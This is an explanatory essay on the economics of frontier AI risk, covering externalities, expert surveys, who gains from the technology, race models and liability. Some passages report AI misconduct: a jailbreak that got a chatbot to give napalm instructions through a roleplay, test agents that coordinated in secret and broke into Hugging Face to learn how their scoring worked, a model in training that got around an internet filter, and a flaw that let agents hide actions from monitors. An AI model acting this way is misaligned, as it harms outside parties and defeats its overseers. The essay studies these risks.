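# How the gains and risks of frontier AI are shared, and how far markets can price the risks

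## What does it mean to say that markets leave out the risks of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos 5, from the company Anthropic, was an example in the summer of 2026. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, build these models, sell access to them and keep much of the profit. If one of the models helped somebody make a dangerous virus, most of the victims would be people who had never signed a contract with the developer, and many would live in other countries. People who say that markets leave out the risks of frontier AI are referring to this mismatch between who profits and who is harmed. The price of the product covers chips, electricity and salaries, but not harm that outsiders might suffer.

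Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, said in his Giblin Lecture that firms and states "capture much of the upside" of frontier technologies and bear "only a fraction of the downside". He gave the lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, and the Australian Treasury published the text as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

### Externalities, public goods and tails

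An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. In the textbook example, a factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the harm his smoke does to the neighbours' health, so he burns more coal than he would if he had to pay for that harm. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when one firm makes a discovery and its rivals learn from it without paying.

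A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp lights the way for every passer-by, including the neighbour who refused to help pay for it, so each neighbour gains by letting the others pay.

Tail risk is the small chance of a very large loss. Leigh gives the example of a bridge that halves everyone's journey but has a tiny chance of collapsing with all of them on it. The bridge would seem excellent to anyone who judged it by ordinary days.

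Very large losses come in two kinds, and the difference matters a good deal. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass deaths or of many billions of dollars in damage, from which society could recover. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the world's population went on growing afterwards. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague with no survivors would be the plain example. Leigh puts the difference into a formula for the welfare of society over time:

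W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from it. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which later wellbeing counts for less, and E is an average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A catastrophe lowers c_t, perhaps severely, before it recovers, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 and so removes everything later from the sum. Leigh adds that a disaster with survivors could belong in the same category as extinction if it permanently ruled out recovery.

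Markets handle catastrophe and extinction differently. Courts could still award damages and insurers could still pay claims after a catastrophe, at least in principle, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive the money.

### From factory smoke to frontier models

The idea of an externality goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described how the private cost of an activity can differ from its cost to society. He used industrial smoke as an example and argued that in the right circumstances a tax could correct the difference. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that he did not use the word "externality".

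Smoke is an easy case, however, because people can see it, an inspector can measure it, and it harms somebody every day. A catastrophe from frontier AI would be a single event with no precedent, so an inspector would have no daily harm to measure. Nobody applied this kind of reasoning to AI models in detail for about a century, and the first work to do so started from public safety.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and co-authors from universities, think tanks and industry published a white paper on regulating "frontier" AI models. They used the term more narrowly than is common today, for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) summarised the case for regulating these models. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Researchers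 had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone found that it reasoned better when told to think step by step. Second, developers cannot reliably stop harmful use. In April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Third, capabilities spread. About two years after GPT-3's release, anyone could download an equally good model for free.

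Frontier models are very expensive to build, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one has a strong reason to sell it widely, even without adequate safeguards, to get its money back. Anderljung and Korinek therefore thought self-regulation was a useful first step but very unlikely to give enough protection, and even less likely to as competition grew. Their diagnosis is close to Pigou's, though they mainly wanted safety standards and government oversight rather than the tax he had proposed. Faivre and Cen have since combined the two lines of thought by listing catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, alongside more familiar ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres.

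### Leigh's five reasons

The claim in the Giblin Lecture is more exact than a complaint that AI companies ignore danger. Leigh writes M for the effort that goes into reducing the risk. The claim is then:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

The left side is the marginal social benefit, or what a little more effort is worth to everybody, and the right side is the marginal private benefit, or what it is worth to whoever pays for it. In his model, effort can slow the growth of dangerous capability or build up defences such as monitoring, testing and research on keeping AI systems under control. Either way, the person paying collects only part of the return, and so pays for too little effort.

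Leigh gives five reasons for the gap. People not yet born have the largest stake in humanity's survival, but they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Survival is a global public good, so each country gains by leaving the expense to others. Companies invest more in capability than in safeguards because they profit from capability, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to rivals and later generations. Nobody has a long record of data on extinction risks, so officials may be greatly underestimating them. Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters, so they tend to focus on crises that voters can see.

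The reasons are not equally strong. The point about the unborn depends, as Leigh acknowledges, on the moral premise that the absence of future lives is a loss. Rejecting that premise narrows the gap but does not close it, because a farmer alive today in Bangladesh also has no contract with a Californian developer. The argument from uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because thin data can produce an estimate that is too high as easily as one that is too low. Leigh's better point is that a species cannot learn from its own extinction, so underestimating the risk does far more harm than overestimating it. Free-riding between countries and the poor rewards for prevention are failings of governments, so they weaken the case for relying on governments to handle what markets leave out.

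### A release that pays its developer

Suppose that releasing a new model earns its developer $20bn but carries a 1% chance of doing $5tn of harm to outsiders. If the developer is worth $1tn, that is the most it can lose, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

The developer's expected loss is at most 1% of $1tn, or $10bn. It earns $20bn from the release, so it expects to come out at least $10bn ahead. The expected harm to society as a whole is 1% of $5tn, or $50bn. The developer's $20bn counts as a gain to society, because its owners are part of society, but that still leaves an expected net loss of $30bn. The developer therefore has a good commercial reason to go ahead with a release that makes society poorer.

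Users of a good product usually get more from it than they pay for it, and the sum so far leaves out this extra benefit. Suppose that benefit is $40bn.

| | Developer | Society, without the users' benefit | Society, with the users' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $20bn | $20bn | $60bn |
| Expected loss | at most $10bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| Balance | at least +$10bn | −$30bn | +$10bn |

The release is now worth making, even though the risk is unchanged and the developer still does not pay for most of it. An unpriced risk therefore does not prove that a release is a mistake, because the price leaves out some of the benefits as well as some of the harms. The developer's profit is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether society gains or loses.

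The developer would stop if the chance of disaster reached 2%, because its expected loss of $20bn would then cancel its earnings. Society, counting the users' benefit, should stop at 1.2%, where the expected harm reaches $60bn. Between 1.2% and 2%, the developer would go ahead even though it should not.

Leigh's inequality is about how much effort goes into safety, and the users' benefit makes no difference to it. Suppose extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% without changing anything else. That is worth $25bn to society but at most $5bn to the developer. If the testing costs $15bn, society would gain $10bn, but the developer would lose at least $10bn. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore skip the testing, even when releasing the model is a good idea overall. So the case for more safety spending is stronger than the case against releasing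 models, though people on both sides of the debate tend to treat the two as the same.

Developers have some motive to guard against extinction, because their owners and staff would die too, and the limit on what the company could pay in damages would not protect them. A polluting factory may lack that motive. But each of these people would bear only a tiny share of the harm, one life out of some eight billion. A developer may also reason that if it holds back, a rival will release a similar model anyway, so it would lose the profit without making the world much safer.

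### Is "low-probability" the right word?

Leigh describes the most serious costs of frontier technologies as low-probability risks, and the example above used a probability of 1%. Many AI researchers would put the chance of the worst outcomes above 1%.

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but lose control of their future for good. The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other respondents answered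 two slightly different versions of the question, one limited to the next hundred years, and the medians for all three versions were 5% or 10%.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

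Researchers were probably about as worried at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, or somewhat more. The median has doubled, but the mean has hardly moved. People asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The respondents also disagree widely. In the latest round, a quarter put the chance at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher, so the "10%" quoted as the view of the experts is only the middle of that range. Most of them do agree that the chance is not negligible, so the commentator Hanania goes a bit far in concluding from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

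Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024, so the results would be too high if worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this concern fairly well. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Still, who answers can matter a great deal. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the kind of person who comes to such an event. Portfolio mentions a different bias in the latest round, which probably includes too few staff from the frontier developers because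 their employers publish less than they used to.

The harder problem is that the answers may not mean much, whoever gives them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions, and another part of the latest survey shows how much framing can change the answers. Researchers put even odds on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their even-odds date for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. If a group's forecasts move by 56 years with the wording, its probabilities are not reliable. AI Impacts itself says that people should treat the figures as rough estimates.

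The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, got different results when it asked about narrower events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked a panel including AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. Members of the public said 35%.

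The institute also asked about a far worse event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Here the answers depended on how fast the technology moves:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The 10% in the last column and the 10% from AI Impacts measure different things. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential if humanity could recover, while a permanent loss of human control that killed few people would count toward the AI Impacts figure but not the institute's. The institute's figures also depend on a scenario, so somebody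 who thinks rapid progress is unlikely would have to reduce the figures in the lower row accordingly.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100bn in losses within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives a similar figure of roughly 15% by 2031. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two groups used different thresholds for deaths and multiplying medians is crude.

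"Low-probability" is the wrong term for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage. The median expert and the median superforecaster both think one is more likely than not by 2050, though an accident that killed 50 people and did far less damage would count. Whether the term fits the worst outcomes depends on the period or number of releases considered. A 10% chance by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 700 a year. Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, and people routinely insure against that. Ten separate releases that each carry a 1% risk of disaster have a nearly 10% chance of at least one disaster.

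The unit matters to the argument about markets because companies decide one release at a time. In the invented example, a developer that put the chance of disaster at 5% would hold the model back out of self-interest, because its expected loss of $50bn would exceed the $20bn it expected to earn. If it put the chance at 1%, it would release the model, and it could probably do the same several times without a disaster, which would give it a growing record of safe releases to cite.

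## Who gets the gains from frontier AI, and who bears the risk?

Leigh complained that developers keep much of the gain from frontier AI and leave most of the risk to other people. The claim about gains became easier to check in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, because its prospectus detailed who owned it. The owners have become extremely rich, at least on paper, but users probably get more of the value than owners do. The claim about risk holds up better, although a large enough disaster would kill the developers too.

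### Who owns a frontier developer

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company. Their stakes were worth nearly $150bn at the offering price of $83 a share, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. That is about $21bn each on average. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each own more than the founders combined, with about 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The offering price valued the company at roughly $1.5tn, so these two stakes were worth about $220bn and $205bn. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported estimates of $135bn to $160bn for Amazon's stake.

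Early investors did well too. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had reportedly invested $1bn since 2023 and built a stake worth more than $14bn. Ordinary savers came late and got little, as the shares on sale made up only about 5% of the company. One analytics firm expected index funds to buy up to 30% of those shares by the end of the year. On that estimate, a nurse whose pension is in an index fund would share less than 2% of Anthropic with millions of others, plus whatever the fund owns indirectly through Amazon and Alphabet.

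Very little of this wealth comes from profits so far. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3bn for the first half of 2026, of which $8.95bn went on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1bn, in the second quarter, but still had an operating loss over the half-year. Much of the money goes to the same few companies that own the shares. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models to their customers. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through them, and they kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

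Fewer people control Anthropic than own it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the founders decide by majority how to vote a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board. So a very small group makes the decisions about risk, and outside shareholders could not easily overrule it.

### What users get

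A $150bn fortune can still be a small share of the value a technology creates. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers as lower prices.

Suppose an inventor cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 to $80. Nordhaus's central estimate is that the inventor can at first keep about 7% of the saving. The inventor sells the chair for $81.40 and makes an extra $1.40, while the buyer saves $18.60. As rivals copy the method, the inventor's share shrinks by about 20% a year.

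Nordhaus got the 7% from the relation between profit margins and productivity growth in the American economy. He could not estimate the 20% from the same data, so he took it from research on how long companies go on renewing their patents. To turn the two numbers into a share of the total benefit, he assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and that investors discount future profits at 10%. A simplified version of the sum is:

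share kept = α(r − g) / (λ + r − g) = 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27 ≈ 1.8%

Here α is the share kept at first, λ is the rate at which it shrinks, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. Nordhaus's own estimates run from 1.3% to 3.3%.

The 2.2% figure is an average over a whole economy, and it leaves out the normal return that any investor expects. It may not fit frontier AI. Drug companies seem to keep far more of the value of a new medicine while the patent lasts. Whether AI companies can do the same depends mostly on how fast rivals catch up. Copying can be quick, as a free model matched GPT-3 after about two years. But Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900bn on computing, and few rivals could match that. Investors seem to expect Anthropic to keep more than the historical average. A company that kept only 2.2% would have to bring the world benefits worth nearly $70tn to be worth $1.5tn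 to its owners.

More direct evidence comes from asking people what AI is worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples of American adults in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to work out how much the average user would need to be paid.

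That average was $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 the summer before. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172bn a year in consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, has since updated the figure to $183bn for July 2026. An earlier article by two of the researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated $97bn for 2024, compared with about $7bn in American revenue for four leading AI companies.

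Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172bn estimate of users' gains with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2bn in 2025, which suggests that users get about twelve times what the companies do. The comparison somewhat understates the companies' share because it leaves out what businesses pay. Anthropic alone took in $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from businesses. But the survey also leaves out most of what those businesses gain, as well as everyone outside the United States. Revenue is also much more than what owners keep. Users very likely get more than owners, but the ratio is unknown.

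The benefit is also very uneven. Half of users said they would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% said they would turn down $500. The average is high because a minority of users reported valuing these tools very highly. The choices were hypothetical, and people don't always answer such questions about money accurately.

If Nordhaus's average did apply to AI, the developer in the previous section's invented release would be too cautious rather than too reckless. It earned $20bn, and a disaster would have cost outsiders $5tn. If $20bn were 2.2% of the total benefits, those benefits would be about $900bn, and society would gain from the release unless the chance of disaster exceeded 18%. The developer would still refuse to release if the chance exceeded 2%.

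That conclusion goes too far because it compares releasing a model with never releasing it, whereas a developer usually has to choose between releasing now and testing for another three months. If the developer waits, users lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for those three months, which consumers may hardly notice. Nguyen reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though developers kept releasing new models. Large benefits to users are therefore a strong argument against banning AI but a much weaker one against slowing it down to make it safer.

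### Who could lose, and who agreed to it

Some of the people who could lose from frontier AI also gain from it, but they did not all accept the risk in the same sense.

| Group | What they gain | Did they agree to the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | Shares and salaries | Yes |
| Customers | The use of the product | To ordinary faults, but hardly to a catastrophe |
| Other firms | Often customers themselves | Not to harm from models they do not use |
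| Bystanders | Cheaper goods, perhaps new medicines | No |
| Countries without a frontier developer | The use of the product, sometimes shares | No |
| Future people | Whatever knowledge and wealth they inherit | They cannot |

Customers are the group whose acceptance of the risk is hardest to judge. Someone who pays for a chatbot accepts that it will sometimes give wrong answers. It is much less clear that they have accepted a small chance that the same company's next model will help somebody start an epidemic. They would face that chance whether or not they subscribed, so their subscription is not evidence of whether they think it is worth taking.

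Business customers can also add to the risk. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because people still have to do the checking. A firm might use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to write a week's worth of software in an hour. The firm keeps the whole saving if it releases the software without review, but if a flaw lets intruders into a hospital's records, the patients bear much of the loss. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will find it profitable to use unchecked work, and that hidden risk will build up across the economy. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the common experience that tired employees approve work they don't have time to read.

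Widespread use of AI does not necessarily mean that the public accepts its risks. In late 2025, 56% of American adults used AI. But 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that relied on an AI agent to find the figures. A person can think the whole industry should slow down and still see no point in being the only one at the office who doesn't use AI.

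A government without a frontier developer can restrict what is sold on its territory, but it cannot inspect a model in California. Its citizens may still own part of the company that developed it. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, has put more than $4.5bn into Anthropic, giving Singaporeans a share of the profits but little say over the risks. Future people have neither shares nor votes, and how to count their interests is a separate question.

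### What happened at Hugging Face

Outsiders have already suffered some harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

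Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

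These cases are good evidence that a developer's test can harm a company that took no part in it, and that the developer may be slow to notice. They are poor evidence about catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, some of the 100 or so incidents may have been trivial, and a count of small incidents doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. The break-in also had an identifiable victim and a rich culprit, so somebody could in principle claim compensation, which might be impossible after a catastrophe.

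Outsiders sometimes gain from the same kind of work. That autumn, agents that OpenAI was using to test its own defences found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. Everyone who runs the program is now a little safer, and most of them paid OpenAI nothing for it.

### Would the developers not die too?

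One objection is that even a selfish developer might be careful, because extinction would kill him and his children too. His life is only one of the eight billion at stake, but people will give up a great deal to stay alive.

Suppose a founder worth $21bn could become $1bn richer by releasing a model early, but the release carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If he would give up his whole fortune to stay alive, the risk costs him $210m, so a selfish founder would release the model and come out $790m better off. If each of the world's eight billion lives is worth only $1m, the same risk costs humanity $80tn.

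He would stop if he put the chance at about 5%, where his expected loss would equal his gain. Self-interest therefore protects the world from developers who think their next model is quite likely to kill them. It offers much less protection when they think the danger is real but small. The calculation is also a little unfair to the founder. Another billion dollars hardly changes the life of somebody who has 21 billion, and most people care about their families and even about strangers, so greed alone is probably not what keeps such a person working on dangerous technology.

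AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains how people who care about humanity could still risk its extinction. In one of its examples, the head of a project must decide whether to run the largest model so far. She believes models will become deadly at some size, but she thinks there is only a 1% chance that this one is. Calling off the project would badly damage her career. Even if she valued humanity's future ten times as much as her career, a 1% chance of losing that future would matter to her only a tenth as much as losing her career. So she goes ahead. The next project leader, with a slightly larger model, can reason the same way.

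AI Impacts also considers a client who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He thinks relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from people, and he doesn't want that. But his own choice makes hardly any difference, so he uses the AI and saves $9,900. If he also expects everyone else to use AI lawyers anyway, he has even less reason to refuse.

How much developers know about the risks of their models depends partly on their incentives, because they decide how much to spend on finding out. If most of the benefit of careful testing goes to other people, a developer will do too little of it and know less than he should about the risks. Some people say that ignorance is the real problem and that the remedy is better research rather than a tax, because developers would not release a model they knew was deadly. They are partly right, since a penalty will not deter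 a developer who wrongly believes that his model is safe and so never expects to pay.

### The "suicide region"

The belief that somebody else will do it anyway matters even more when two rivals are racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this belief could lead both to take a risk that neither would take alone. Tan models two rivals, mainly with the United States and China in mind, competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do.

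Whoever deploys AGI first pays an investment cost, I. With probability π, the system is safe and creates a prize worth V. The follower gets a share S of the prize, and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π, the system causes a disaster that costs each player D, including the one who waited. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines. A player who compares leading with following can therefore cross it out. Leading is better whenever

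V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D has disappeared. However terrible the disaster would be, it does not affect this comparison.

Suppose the prize is worth $500bn, the investment costs $100bn, the chance of safety is 90%, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero.

| | If disaster costs each player $10tn | If disaster costs each player $20tn |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −$650bn | −$1,650bn |
| Let the rival deploy first | −$1,000bn | −$2,000bn |
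| Advantage of going first | $350bn | $350bn |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is $350bn better than going second, even though both players expect to lose heavily. Doubling the cost of disaster makes going first and going second worse by the same amount, so the difference between them is still $350bn.

A player who could ignore its rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff were positive. When the winner takes everything, that requires

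V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the lower cost of disaster, this means a prize of more than about $1.2tn. The race, by contrast, begins once the prize is worth about $111bn. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", because in it each player would rather deploy than follow, while expecting to be worse off than if nobody had. If disaster would cost $20tn, the top of the range rises to about $2.3tn and the bottom stays where it was. A worse disaster therefore widens the range instead of discouraging the players. (The paper prints a more complicated condition for the region to exist, but it does not follow from Tan's own thresholds. In a winner-takes-all race, the region exists whenever disaster is possible and costs something.)

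Under nuclear deterrence in this model, a country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back. Because waiting avoids the disaster, the country weighs the disaster's harm when deciding whether to attack, and greater harm discourages attack. In the AGI race, by contrast, Tan assumes that waiting gives no protection.

The model's result depends on that assumption. In the table, both players do best in the last row, where neither deploys. A player who trusted its rival to wait would wait too, because zero is better than a loss of $650bn. The players race only if each expects the other to go ahead, at the same moment and with the same level of danger. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race has begun and cooperation can last if disaster is costly enough. "Forced to race"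 is therefore too strong, and it would be fairer to say that distrust can make racing rational.

A race also requires that almost all of the prize go to the winner. If the follower got 30%, the race in the example would begin only when the prize reached about $278bn, instead of $111bn. If the two companies shared the prize equally, neither would have any reason to hurry. Nordhaus found that innovators usually lose their advantage to imitators, which suggests that the winner may not keep most of the prize. People cannot fully maintain both that users receive nearly all the benefit of AI and that the first company to AGI will own the future. Still, a company may race because it believes the winner will take everything, even if that belief is wrong.

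Tan's model leaves out users and everyone else outside the race, and its measure of what is good for society adds up only the two players' payoffs. Early deployment would look far worse if the measure included the harm to billions of other people, and better if it included the benefit to users.

Suppose now that each player in the model thinks it is the more careful of the two. One puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 85%. By its own estimate, going first then cuts the chance of a $10tn loss by five percentage points, which is worth $500bn. That gives it another reason to go first, larger than the original advantage of $350bn. The cost of disaster now affects the decision again, but it encourages racing, because the player who fears disaster most has the most reason to hurry. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their work in roughly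 these terms. They may all be sincere, but at most one of them can be the most careful.

### More rivals, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is about companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed improve a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while those spent on safety make disaster less likely but delay AGI.

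If an industry's total spending is fixed, adding companies leads each to spend a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Each company expects to gain from reaching AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a university article (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

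Giving companies more resources always speeds up AI development, but whether it also makes them more dangerous depends on how many are competing. A richer company with few rivals can afford to spend more on safety as well as speed, but when there are many rivals, the extra money makes disaster more likely. Restricting computer chips to slow AI down could therefore also reduce safety work if the industry is small.

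Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible promises. If one company can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being late. Their model also explains why a company might ask for regulation while racing at full speed. It may sincerely prefer a slower race under rules that bind everyone, but not want to slow down alone.

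### What developers said and did in 2026

Anthropic has behaved much like that company. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to make the same commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

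Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus to investors. In a commentary on it, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The company plans to use AI to build better AI, which it calls "closing the loop", and says it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Its computing contracts may put more pressure on it to keep going than its outside shareholders do. Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether it uses it or not, so a long pause would leave it with enormous bills and less income to pay them. Outside shareholders are not the main source of pressure, since the founders control most of the votes.

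Companies did sometimes stop on their own, though, which a simple story about racing does not predict. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it got around a weak internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown OpenAI expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused reinforcement training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days.

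In Tan's model, a company in the suicide region would have kept going. One explanation for OpenAI's pause is that it was not in the region, because losing 11 days did not mean losing the race. Another is that the danger was not entirely shared. If an agent broke out of OpenAI's systems and attacked somebody, OpenAI in particular would face lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment. Harm that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, so it gives the leader a reason to wait. The pause therefore shows that developers respond to risks they would be blamed for, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop for a danger that threatened everyone equally.

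OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Rivals had even less information, and a competitor that cannot tell whether OpenAI has slowed down has little reason to slow down itself. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the companies may therefore matter more than an 11-day pause.

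## Can liability make developers pay for a catastrophe?

OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that developers respond to harm that people would blame them for. Liability law adds a financial reason to respond, because someone who has suffered harm can sue whoever caused it, and a court can order the defendant to pay damages. This part of the law, called tort, covers most private wrongs other than broken contracts, so people can sue a developer they have never dealt with.

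Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives a firm a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a test costs $3m and would cut the chance of a $1bn accident from 1% to 0.5%. A firm that expects to pay for the accident would save $5m in expected damages by running the test, so it will run the test even if nobody orders it to. In theory, the firm will keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, which is also where society would want it to stop. The government does not have to know which precautions work, which is an advantage with frontier AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies.

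All of this depends on victims winning in court and then collecting the money, and a catastrophe could make both impossible.

### What a claimant must prove

American law offers three main routes to damages.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury | Showing what a careful developer would have done differently |
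| Product liability | The developer sold a product with a defect, and the defect caused an injury | Most courts have not decided whether a model is a product |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused an injury, even if the developer was careful | Persuading a judge that building or releasing a model is such an activity |

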